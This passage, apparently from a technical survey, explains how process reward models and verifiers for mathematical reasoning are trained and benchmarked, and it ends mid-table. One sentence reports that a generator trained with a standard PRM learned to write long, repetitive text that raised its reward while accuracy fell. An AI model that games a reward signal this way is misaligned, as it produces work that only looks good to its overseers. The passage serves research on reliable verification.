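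The result is exact for any two language models, even a badly trained pair, but it concerns $r(y)$, the model's own score, not whether the answers are right. Gao and colleagues identify the practical weakness, which is that training constrains only the total, so many ways of dividing it among the steps fit the same label. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues used, a 300-token solution needs a total of 2.2 for a predicted 90% chance of being right. The trained copy can reach that total by making every token about 16% more probable, or by making a few formatting tokens far more probable.

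Even so, the method selected answers well. Yuan and colleagues trained on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and scored each solution by its lowest step score. They averaged accuracy on MATH-500 over three generators and over 4, 16 and 64 candidates. The best version, trained on pairs of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, reached 50.4%, and the cross-entropy version reached 48.4%. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels for the same problems reached 47.8%, and its data collection and training used 38.8 times as much computing power as the cross-entropy version's. Further training on those rollout labels did not improve the implicit model.

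Much of this accuracy may come from what the language model had learned before verifier training. Ranking solutions by the original model's probabilities gave 45.8% accuracy. A single sample was correct 39.1% of the time on average, so this ranking accounted for about 60% of the total improvement over a single sample.

Implicit rewards need only answer labels, which makes them attractive for reinforcement learning, where the verifier has to be updated as the generator changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, a method that retrains the verifier on the answer labels of each new batch of solutions. It then rewards the generator with both the implicit step scores and the final outcome. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding tests after 240 training steps, compared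 with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. Both versions scored 20% on the 2024 AIME.

Cui and colleagues warn that outcome rewards may encourage correct answers with incorrect reasoning. They train their step rewards on the same outcomes, so the incentive remains. The loss raises the total score of every solution with a correct answer, whether or not its reasoning is sound. As with an ordinary ORM, a bad step in such a solution can still score low if similar steps usually appear in solutions with wrong answers.

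Implicit rewards also do worse at finding errors than at choosing answers. Gao and colleagues trained several verifiers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and compared the original method with their own, which trains the score at every point in the solution instead of only the total. Their method raised best-of-n accuracy slightly, from 25.1% to 28.1%, and raised the average F1 score on *ProcessBench* much more, from 25.4 to 39.1. The *ProcessBench* solutions had a different format from the training data, which may have hurt the original method most. When they gave later parts of a solution more weight in training, the verifier got better at choosing answers and worse at locating errors. Giving earlier parts more weight had the opposite effect.

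*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other methods that infer step scores from similarly indirect evidence, including one that labels steps by whether the final answer is right.

### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tie the step scores to the answer more tightly. Their verifier predicts $h_t$, the chance that a solution first goes wrong at step $t$, given that it has not gone wrong before. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that it never goes wrong is

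$$S_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

This product is the solution's score. It looks like the product of step scores that Lightman and colleagues used, but the training is different. Zhang and colleagues define "going wrong" as entering a state from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. By that definition, a solution with a right answer never went wrong, and its loss is

$$-\log S_T = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log(1-h_t)$$

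Minimising this loss pushes every $h_t$ toward zero, including at the false steps of an unsound correct answer. If the verifier gives the misread number of pencils an $h$ of 0.9, that step contributes 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 for an $h$ of 0.1. Training therefore penalises the verifier most when it confidently identifies a real mistake. Math-Shepherd's labels would have marked the misreading as wrong in some cases, but conditional reward modelling uses those labels to locate the first error only in solutions with wrong answers.

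For selecting answers, the location of those errors proved essential. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the verifier with different amounts of first-error data and tested them on MATH-500:

| Share of first-error labels used | 8 candidates | 32 candidates | 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

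With answer labels alone, accuracy fell steeply as the number of candidates grew and ended below majority voting, at 44.8%. With all the labels, the verifier did slightly better than a standard PRM trained on the same data, which reached 54.6% with 128 candidates. In reinforcement learning without reference answers, the standard PRM's rewards rose while accuracy fell, because the generator learned to write long, repetitive text. The conditional version avoided this problem. It is good at keeping step scores consistent with the outcome, so it is less suitable for rejecting a correct answer reached through bad reasoning.

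### Scoring correctness and promise separately

A verifier can also predict both quantities. Chen and colleagues gave theirs two output layers. One predicts whether each step is correct, using labels from DeepSeek-V3, a language model that judged the steps directly. The other predicts the chance of a right answer, using rollout or answer-only labels. The score after step $t$ is

$$f_t = g_t + \beta h_t$$

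where $g_t$ combines the correctness scores so far, $h_t$ is the predicted chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how much the latter counts. (This $h$ is good when high, unlike the chance of an error in conditional reward modelling.) The formula comes from A*, a classic route-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost still to come.

This verifier can penalise a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning if it learned to recognise the flaw from DeepSeek-V3's labels. Two finished solutions with the same answer should have similar promise $h$, so their ranking would depend on the correctness score $g$. When the answers differ, promise can outweigh correctness. With $\beta=1$, an unsound solution with $g=0.3$ and $h=0.95$ scores 1.25, while a sounder one with $g=0.8$ and $h=0.4$ scores 1.20. With $\beta=0.5$, the sounder solution scores higher.

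On *PRMBench*, the correctness score was better at finding errors in early steps, the success score was better in later ones, and the combined score beat both throughout. When selecting among 512 candidates per problem, with verifiers and a generator based on Qwen2.5-7B, the combined score chose a correct answer on 63.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 58.4% for a PRM that scored only correctness and 60.4% for one trained with Math-Shepherd labels. As the number of candidates rose from 128 to 512, accuracy fell by about two points with the correctness-only PRM and rose by one with the combined verifier. Chen and colleagues did not check the reasoning behind the selected answers, so it is unknown whether adding the success score makes that reasoning more or less accurate.

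## Labels from written critiques, planted errors and proof checkers

Rollout labels need no annotators, but nobody reads the labeled steps. Other methods examine the reasoning itself without paying people to mark every step. A language model can write a critique of the solution, a program can plant an error in a sound solution and record its location, or a proof checker can test whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

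### Verifiers that write a critique

A standard verifier reads a solution and outputs a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues had the verifier produce text instead. In their simplest version, the model reads the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". It is trained with ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target for right answers and "No" for wrong ones. With only this change of format, the verifier did about as well as a standard one or slightly better.

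The fuller version first writes a critique that goes through the solution step by step, then answers the same question. Different critiques of one solution can lead to different scores, so the researchers sampled $K=32$ critiques $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and averaged:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{Yes}\mid x,\,y,\,c_k)$$

Writing a critique lets the verifier redo the solution's calculations. In one GSM8K problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution used $10 as the price of both services together and got a discounted price of $8. A standard verifier scored the solution 0.999. The generative verifier worked out that the pair should cost $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

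The main experiments used Gemini 1.0 Pro as the generator and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 verifier trained on GSM8K. Selecting answers with the verifier raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, which was much harder than anything in the verifier's training data, accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates.

Any trained verifier would produce much of that improvement. On a set of abstract algebra questions, a single sample was right 37.9% of the time, selection by a standard verifier reached 50%, and selection by the generative one reached 53.5%, so the critiques added 3.5 of the 15.6 points. On MATH, the generative verifier matched the standard one's best-of-32 result with only five solutions per problem. But at 32 critiques per solution, it had to generate 160 critiques per problem, which is a lot of extra text.

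### How answer-only labels return

Gemini 1.0 Pro also wrote the critiques for training. The researchers kept a critique only if its verdict matched the answer-only label, which a guess does half the time. Suppose Gemini finds the real mistake in a wrong-answer solution with probability $q$ and otherwise guesses the verdict. Among the critiques that pass the filter, the share that found the mistake is

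$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)/2}=\frac{2q}{1+q}$$

If $q$ is 0.3, only 46% of the "No" critiques in the training set identify a real mistake. To address this, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini a second solution that had reached the right answer to compare with the first. If this raised $q$ to 0.7, the share would be 82%. They left the second solution out of the verifier's training input because the verifier would not have one at test time. Verifiers trained on these critiques selected answers significantly better.

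A reference solution doesn't solve the problem of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning. The pencil solution, whose two mistakes cancel to give 41, has the answer-only label "Yes". The filter therefore removes a critique that points out that 3 × 12 is not 34 and concludes "No", but keeps one that misses both mistakes and concludes "Yes". Even a critique that reports both mistakes and explains that they cancel must conclude "Yes" to stay in the training set, which trains the verifier to score the solution highly.

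The filtered data therefore contains no rejected solution with a right answer. On StrategyQA, most of the approved solutions would have bad reasoning. DeepSeek's meta-verifier checks whether the faults reported in a proof are real. A similar check here would remove invented criticisms, but it would not restore the correct ones the filter discarded.

Like an ORM, a generative verifier can still learn to recognise a false step from solutions with wrong answers. But Zhang and colleagues' examples of it finding subtle errors are all solutions with wrong answers, and their selection results measure only whether the final answer is right.

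### ThinkPRM

A generative verifier can also judge each step separately. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three formats: a single verdict on the answer, a verdict on each step, and a short critique before each step's verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used the third format for ThinkPRM and filtered the critiques with human step labels.

"Process Reward Models That Think" used QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, to critique solutions from PRM800K. The paper kept only critiques that were not too long and whose verdict on every step matched the human label. Collection stopped at 1,000 critiques, which used about 8,000 step labels. The paper then trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to write similar critiques. Training the largest took four and a half hours on one GPU.

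Critiques rarely pass this filter by luck. With eight steps, random verdicts would all match the human labels once in 256 tries. A critique that approved every step would pass only if the annotators had found no error. The human labels also mark false steps in solutions that reach the right answer, so the filter keeps critiques that find them. PRM800K has few such solutions, however, because most of its solutions have wrong answers.

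Khalifa and colleagues compared the two filters. Keeping only critiques that matched every step label left 65,000, while keeping all those with the right verdict on the final answer left 128,000. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on each set and used it to guide a beam search. The verifier trained on the answer-filtered critiques was clearly worse, despite having almost twice as much data. The test counted correct answers, so the answer-only filter did worse even on the measure closest to its own criterion. The comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from correct answers with unsound reasoning, because the stricter filter also removes critiques whose correct verdict on a wrong answer was a guess.

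The main comparison was with a standard PRM built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM's F1 score on *ProcessBench* was up to 8 points higher. It also selected correct answers more often outside mathematics, by 8 points on 86 physics questions (about seven questions) and 4.5 points on 200 programming problems (about nine problems). On 100 problems from MATH-500, it did as well or better.

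ThinkPRM learned from more information than its number of labels suggests, because it trained on critiques that were written by a 32-billion-parameter model and can each run to thousands of tokens. The base models could also reason before this training, but they were poor verifiers. When the researchers prompted them to judge solutions, the models often repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, or solved the problem themselves and gave no usable verdict. Changing a few words of the instructions could change the F1 score by 3 or 4 points. Training raised the smallest model's score by more than 70 points, and much of that gain presumably came from learning to finish in the required format.

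ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which gives best-of-n little basis for ranking the solutions it accepts. Once ThinkPRM rejects a step, it is more likely to reject the next ones, even correct ones. Sampling four critiques instead of one improved beam search by more than 5 points. Telling the model to check its work again helped about as much for the same number of tokens.

### Tools and finer scores

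Language models can make arithmetic mistakes in critiques as well as in solutions, so *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives its verifier access to Python. The verifier checks each solution in two directions. It works forward from the problem to check whether each step is enough to support the next, and backward from the answer to check whether the answer meets every condition in the problem.

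They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 15,000 examples of such checks whose verdicts matched the solutions' labels. They then used reinforcement learning on 50,000 more solutions, with a reward of 1 for a matching verdict and −1 otherwise. The verifier is prompted to judge whether the solving process is correct, but the data pairs each question with a reference answer, so the labels presumably record only whether the final answers match. If so, the verifier receives −1 whenever it correctly rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning.

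The table gives the share of right answers when different verifiers chose among 128 candidates:

| Verifier | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentV-RL, 4 billion parameters | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to judge in text | 72.4% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 55.4% | 91.5% | 40.0% |

The paper's main claim is a gain of up to 25.2 points over the best ORMs. That figure matches the gap on MATH-500 to an ORM that scored 53.8%, but the gap to the best ORM there is 23.6 points. Prompting Qwen3-4B without the new training accounts for 17 of those 23.6 points, and the training and tools together added the other 6.6. On the AIME, the lead over the Qwen PRM is two problems out of 30.

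Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, trained no verifier and so needed no labels. They changed how to read a score from an existing language model. An ordinary judge reports only its most likely score. If it gives a 60% chance to 18 out of 20 and 40% to 19, it reports 18, and it also reports 18 for a solution with a 90% chance of 18 and 10% of 17. Kwok and colleagues take the average over all the possible scores, which is 18.4 for the first solution and 17.9 for the second. With $G$ possible scores $v_1,\dots,v_G$, $C$ criteria and $K$ repeated judgements, the result is

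$$R=\frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,\,k}\bar v_{c,k}, \qquad \bar v_{c,k}=\sum_{g} v_g\,p_{c,k}(v_g)$$

where $p_{c,k}(v_g)$ is the model's probability for score $v_g$ under criterion $c$ on the $k$th judgement.

In one programming task, the ordinary judge compared a successful attempt with a failed one 100 times. On a five-point scale, it gave both the same score 88 times and scored the successful attempt higher 12 times. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have made it right about 56 times. Averaging over the five scores made it right 69 times, and averaging over 20 scores made it right 77 times.

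The method raised accuracy on the AIME from 71.5% to 90.0% and on HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, from 52.0% to 73.3%. An earlier method that compares solutions in pairs had already reached 86.0% on the AIME and the same 73.3% on HMMT, though it used more comparisons. All these figures, like those for *AgentV-RL*, measure only final-answer accuracy.

Kwok and colleagues do not train their verifier, so what it judges depends mainly on the criteria in the prompt, which could cover the reasoning alone. They used its scores to reward reasoning while training an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH. The model reached a given accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps, but accuracy here also meant getting the right answers.

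### Planted errors

Someone who puts a mistake into a sound solution already knows which step is wrong. The label is certain only if the original solution really was sound and the change really made it unsound. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, used a symbolic prover, a program that works out what follows from given facts and rules, to check both:

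1. The system builds a chain of steps from some facts to a conclusion, and the prover confirms that every step follows.
2. The system chooses a step and changes it to suit the rule used there. It may alter the conclusion, apply the rule backwards or corrupt a fact.
3. The prover tests whether the altered conclusion follows from the earlier steps anyway. If it does, the system rejects the example.
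4. The system recomputes the later steps as if the altered one were true.
5. The researchers turn both chains into ordinary prose, with the same names and background.

Suppose Omar is a baker and every baker owns an oven. The sound step is that Omar owns an oven, and the altered one is that he owns a van. If other facts state that every baker delivers bread and everyone who delivers bread owns a van, the altered step is true and should not be labeled an error. If the altered step doesn't follow from the facts, the later steps build on it, perhaps concluding that Omar pays road tax. If they still mentioned the oven, a verifier that read the whole solution could find the planted error from the mismatch without checking any logic.

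The prover can't use the same test for a rule applied backwards, because the conclusion may happen to be true. For these errors, the system checks the form of the step instead. Such errors are valuable training examples because answer-only labels mark a true conclusion as correct even when the step that produced it is invalid.

Chi and Wang trained PRMs on 20,000 examples and had them choose among eight candidates on seven reasoning tests. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% with a Qwen model. The best existing verifiers they tested from the same two families scored only slightly lower, at 57.5% and 61.0%. On the mathematical solutions in *ProcessBench*, the Llama verifier's F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. Even 19.2 is very low, about half the score Gao and colleagues reached with a much smaller model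 trained only on mathematical answers.

The low score may reflect the move from logic to mathematics, but planted errors may also differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. Models tend to go wrong where the problem is hard for them, so their mistakes often look plausible. The system instead picks a step and applies one of a fixed set of changes to it. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover all natural errors.

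More examples from the same templates can't cover the natural errors those templates miss. Suppose the templates cover 60% of natural errors, and a verifier finds 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. It finds 62% overall, and finding every covered error would raise this only to 68%. PRISM, the method that trains on pairs of steps, improved much more on planted errors than on natural ones, which also suggests that the two kinds of error differ.

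Planted errors can be hard to find, but that doesn't mean they resemble the errors a generator makes. On 100 of Chi and Wang's chains, each with seven to ten steps, GPT-5 located the first error 57.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 did so 82.5% of the time.

### Step labels from proof checkers

A proof checker can label models' naturally occurring mistakes if the steps are written in a formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called FoVer that uses Z3, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and Isabelle, which checks mathematical proofs.

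A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Z3 tests this by looking for a situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. If there is none, the step is valid. Suppose that a problem gives three facts: it is raining, if it rains the match is off, and if the match is off the pub is full. It asks whether the pub is full, and a model answers:

1. It is raining, and if it rains the match is off, so the match is off.
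2. The match is off, and if it rains the match is off, so the pub is full.

The first step's conclusion is true whenever its premises are. For the second step, Z3 finds a counterexample in which the match is off and the pub is empty, so the step is labelled "incorrect". The final answer is still right, because the unused fact about the pub supports it. An answer-only label would mark the solution as good and miss the faulty step. A lenient reader might excuse the error as a slip in citing the wrong fact, but the checker would still label the step "incorrect".

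Z3 checks each step on its own, so a valid step that builds on an earlier mistake still counts as correct, whereas Uesato and colleagues label such a step incorrect.

Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps written by two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Half of the steps came from logic puzzles and the other half from formal proofs of answers to grade-school word problems. Overall, half of the steps were wrong. Labelling a solution takes one run of the checker and no rollouts.

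Different checkers rarely disagree about a formal statement. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) compared Z3 with Isabelle on steps from a Qwen model's solutions. The two never contradicted each other in the 30,932 cases where both reached a definite verdict. But both received the same formal statements, so their agreement is no evidence that those statements match what the model wrote in English.

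### What translation loses

If a model misreads 5 loose pencils as 7, a translator may record 7 as a given fact. The sum 3 × 12 + 7 = 43 then has a valid proof, and the checker accepts it. A checker can also reject sound reasoning. Someone who writes that Tom is taller than Ann and Ann is taller than Bo, so Tom is taller than Bo, leaves out the rule that connects the two comparisons, and the checker rejects the step unless the translator adds that rule. But a translator that freely supplies missing rules may also fill a real gap in the argument, and the checker will then accept reasoning that the solution never contained.

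Kamoi and colleagues have the models write solutions in formal language from the start, so the solutions need no translation and the checker labels exactly the text the PRM trains on. For the word problems, the original conditions still have to be translated into formal premises, and a mistake there would go undetected.

The PRM is trained on formal text but then has to judge ordinary prose. The table compares each base model, used as a verifier without further training, with the same model after FoVer training. The first row gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The other rows give the share of right answers when the verifier chose among seven candidates.

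| Test | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in *ProcessBench* (AUROC) | 67.4% | 77.3% | 75.9% | 85.8% |
| Logic in ordinary language | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Puzzles about time, tracking objects and sorting | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

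Training on formal steps made the verifiers clearly better at recognising bad steps in ordinary mathematics, by about ten points. It improved their choice of answers much less, by 1.4 to 2.4 points in mathematics and logic. With only seven candidates, many problems have either no right answer to choose or so many that almost any verifier succeeds. Gains on the other tasks were larger, but mostly for the weaker Llama model. For Qwen3-4B, a newer model, the average over five tests rose from 86.5% to 87.2%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.2% to 91.6%.

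The trained verifiers can also be too strict. One solution involved finding a whole number between 189/45 and 245/45, and it rounded the upper limit from 5.444… to 5.44. The rounding can't affect the answer, but the FoVer verifier gave the step a score of 0.68, while the untrained model gave it 1.00. Kamoi and colleagues rank solutions by their lowest step score, so one harmless approximation can rank a sound solution below an unsound one.

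Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain why training on formal steps carries over to informal ones. In simplified form, their bound on the error $R$ for informal tasks is

$$R \;\le\; \hat{R} + \Delta + D(1+2L) + \varepsilon_m$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the error on the formal training data, $\Delta$ is the rate of wrong labels, $D$ is the distance between the formal and informal steps, $L$ measures how sharply the verifier's scores can change, and $\varepsilon_m$ shrinks as the number of examples $m$ grows. More data does not change $D$. The bound is not useful for FoVer, because Isabelle proofs and English prose can nearly always be told apart. When two kinds of text can always be told apart, $D$ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 1, which is true of any error rate's upper limit. Any explanation of the transfer has to rest on what valid steps in the two languages have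 in common, which $D$ does not measure.

### Guarantees, costs and missed errors

The labels differ most in how they treat a solution with a right answer but a false step. The table separates the two ways of filtering critiques because only one uses the final answer.

| Source of the label | What it guarantees | Main cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques filtered by the answer | The verdict agrees with the final answer | Writing many critiques | Flaws in solutions with right answers |
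| Critiques filtered by human step labels | The verdicts agree with a person's | Writing critiques, and some human labels | Whatever the annotators missed |
| Planted errors | The altered step is invalid where it stands | Building and proving sound solutions | Kinds of error outside the templates |
| Proof checker | The formal step is valid or invalid | Getting solutions in formal language | Misread problems and mistranslated steps |

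With either filter, a critique can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason, because both compare verdicts and neither examines the explanation.

Planted errors and proof checkers give the most reliable labels, but only for reasoning that a program can represent. Critiques can label reasoning in any text, including the physics questions on which ThinkPRM did well, but their labels are only as reliable as the filter used to select the critiques. Khalifa and colleagues suggest filtering with rollout labels where human step labels are unavailable. The critique labels would then depend on final-answer correctness again, because rollout labels do.

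Researchers could instead filter critiques using formal labels. A model would critique steps that Z3 or Isabelle had already checked, and the researchers would keep only the critiques whose verdicts matched the formal labels, without using the final answer. Kamoi and colleagues trained only verifiers that output a score and left critiques to later work, partly because writing a critique can take several times as much compute as writing the solution.

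## How verifiers are tested for finding errors

Answer accuracy doesn't measure whether a verifier recognises unsound reasoning, because the verifier gets the same credit for a right answer whether or not the reasoning is sound.

The measure can also penalise a verifier that detects bad reasoning. Suppose that each of eight candidates has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer through sound reasoning, a 20% chance of reaching it through unsound reasoning and a 60% chance of being wrong. One verifier identifies right answers perfectly but ignores the reasoning. Another identifies sound reasoning perfectly and picks at random if no candidate is sound.

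| Verifier | Selects a right answer | Selects a sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of answers | 98% | 49% |
| Perfect judge of reasoning | 87% | 83% |

The verifier that judges reasoning would score 11 points lower if measured by best-of-n accuracy. Kawabata and Sugawara avoided this by measuring rationale accuracy on a fixed mix of candidate solutions. Other researchers give the verifier one solution at a time and check whether it finds the error.

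### ProcessBench

In *ProcessBench*, the verifier is given a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps, and must identify the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none. Zheng and colleagues used 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve Llama and Qwen models generated the solutions, and half of those in each set have the right final answer. Among the solutions with the right final answer, experts found errors in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

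Let $E$ be the share of faulty solutions for which the verifier names exactly the right step, and $C$ the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. The score for each set is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2EC}{E+C}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. One PRM accepted 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two shares, is 7.7, while their ordinary average is 49.5. The overall score is the average of the four F1 scores.

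The table shows some of the scores as of December 2024. The first three rows are general language models, which Zheng and colleagues prompted to criticise the solutions.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
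| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

Researchers still use the test, mostly for small verifiers. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a PRM trained on rollout labels averaged 27.7, and one trained on changes in the chance of success averaged 36.6. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports gains, without any step labels, of 8 to 14 points over a prompted language model. But published comparisons rely heavily on old general models. *GPRM* (November 2026) lists Llama-3.3-70B at 58.0 and Qwen2.5-72B at 61.2, the same scores they had in 2024. Since o1-mini had already reached 87.9, the test probably does little to distinguish the best current models.

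PRMs that output a score for each step need a cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the highest F1 on the GSM8K part of the test, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* chose it on the MATH part. Both papers therefore tuned the cutoff on some of the data used to test the verifier.

Faulty solutions with right answers need a separate score, because a high average doesn't guarantee that a verifier catches their errors. They make up only 521 of the 2,221 faulty solutions, so a verifier could miss every error in them, locate every error in the others, and still average 88.8, slightly more than o1-mini.

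### PRMBench

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) requires verifiers to judge every step of a solution and sorts the errors by type. GPT-4o created the errors by rewriting fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular faults. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the examples and found the changes correct and reasonable in over 92% of them, so up to 8% of the changes may be flawed.

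The table gives the nine categories, with scores for people and for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM in the original comparison.

| What the verifier has to handle | People | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| A redundant step | 80.2 | 50.4 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 |
| A statement that contradicts known facts | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| A step that contradicts another step | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| A rule borrowed from a field where it doesn't apply | 81.3 | 72.2 |
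| A false statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 |
| A missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| A subtly altered statement that still looks right | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Different correct solutions to one problem | 96.2 | 99.4 |

Overall, people scored 83.8 and the PRM 68.2. The best models of any kind, o1-mini and an early Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, scored 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on only a 394-example sample. Some of the PRM's largest deficits are on redundant steps and circular reasoning. A redundant step can be true, so a verifier that judges only soundness should accept it and will score lower here.

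The overall measure, PRMScore, averages two F1 scores. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which applies the method to medicine, gives it as

$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac12 F_1^{\text{wrong}} + \tfrac12 F_1^{\text{correct}}$$

These are ordinary F1 scores, unlike the one in *ProcessBench*. $F_1^{\text{wrong}}$ combines the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags with the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and $F_1^{\text{correct}}$ does the same for correct steps. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so a verifier that accepted every step would score about 46. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0. Another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones.

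Song and colleagues also had seven PRMs choose the best of eight solutions to each problem from MATH and OlympiadBench. The PRMs' PRMScores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5, but their accuracy in this best-of-8 test ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%. Math-Shepherd's PRM, which had the lowest PRMScore, chose more right answers than Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which had the highest. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.05, where a value near 0 means almost no relationship. With so few verifiers and such small differences in accuracy, chance may largely determine the best-of-8 ranking. The result is therefore weak evidence that finding errors doesn't help a verifier choose answers, and stronger evidence that best-of-8 accuracy barely separates these verifiers.

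Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, as PRISM's uneven gains suggested. The solutions come from PRM800K, so a PRM trained on that dataset may have seen the original versions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves such PRMs out of its *PRMBench* comparison for this reason.

### The Qwen team's comparison of labels

In January 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team published *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, which compares three sources of step labels. For rollout labels, Qwen models wrote eight completions from each step of 860,000 solutions. For model-judged labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked each step of the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, which supplied 264,000 examples after the team removed those that overlapped with the tests.

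The team trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) on each set. For the best-of-8 test, they used each PRM to choose among eight solutions generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, then averaged answer accuracy over seven test sets.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, published Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
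| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Majority voting, no verifier | – | 66.2% | – |

The two tests rank the three main label sources in opposite orders. A researcher who looked only at best-of-8 would choose the new rollout labels, although the PRM trained on human labels was 16 points better at finding errors. They might also conclude that none of the four PRMs was useful, since none beat majority voting.

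The reversal in best-of-8 is small, however. The PRM trained on rollout labels scored one point higher on average than the one trained on human labels, and about two thirds of that gap comes from a 4.8-point lead on Minerva Math, one of the seven sets. The PRM trained on human labels was slightly better on OlympiadBench. The difference on *ProcessBench* is much larger and easier to explain.

On GSM8K, the PRM trained on rollout labels had the best F1 of the three, 74.0. On Omni-MATH's olympiad problems, it located 12.1% of errors and accepted only 54.4% of error-free solutions, while the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels located 29.8% and accepted 86.3%, even though PRM800K contains only MATH problems. Rollout labels often mark correct steps in hard problems as wrong, so the PRM trained on them learned to reject correct solutions.

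The comparison between rollouts and the model judge is the fairest because both were used to label the same solutions. The human-labelled PRM800K solutions came from a different generator, so the solutions themselves may explain part of the human labels' advantage.

### Right answers with errors in their reasoning

The Qwen team then tested PRMs on the 521 solutions in *ProcessBench* that reach the right answer despite an error. The paper's average weights the four problem sets equally, so the seven GSM8K cases count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. The last column pools all the cases instead.

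| PRM | Errors located, average of four sets | Errors located, all 521 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 13.9% | 14% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 17% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2, which uses implicit rewards | 27.4% | 21% |
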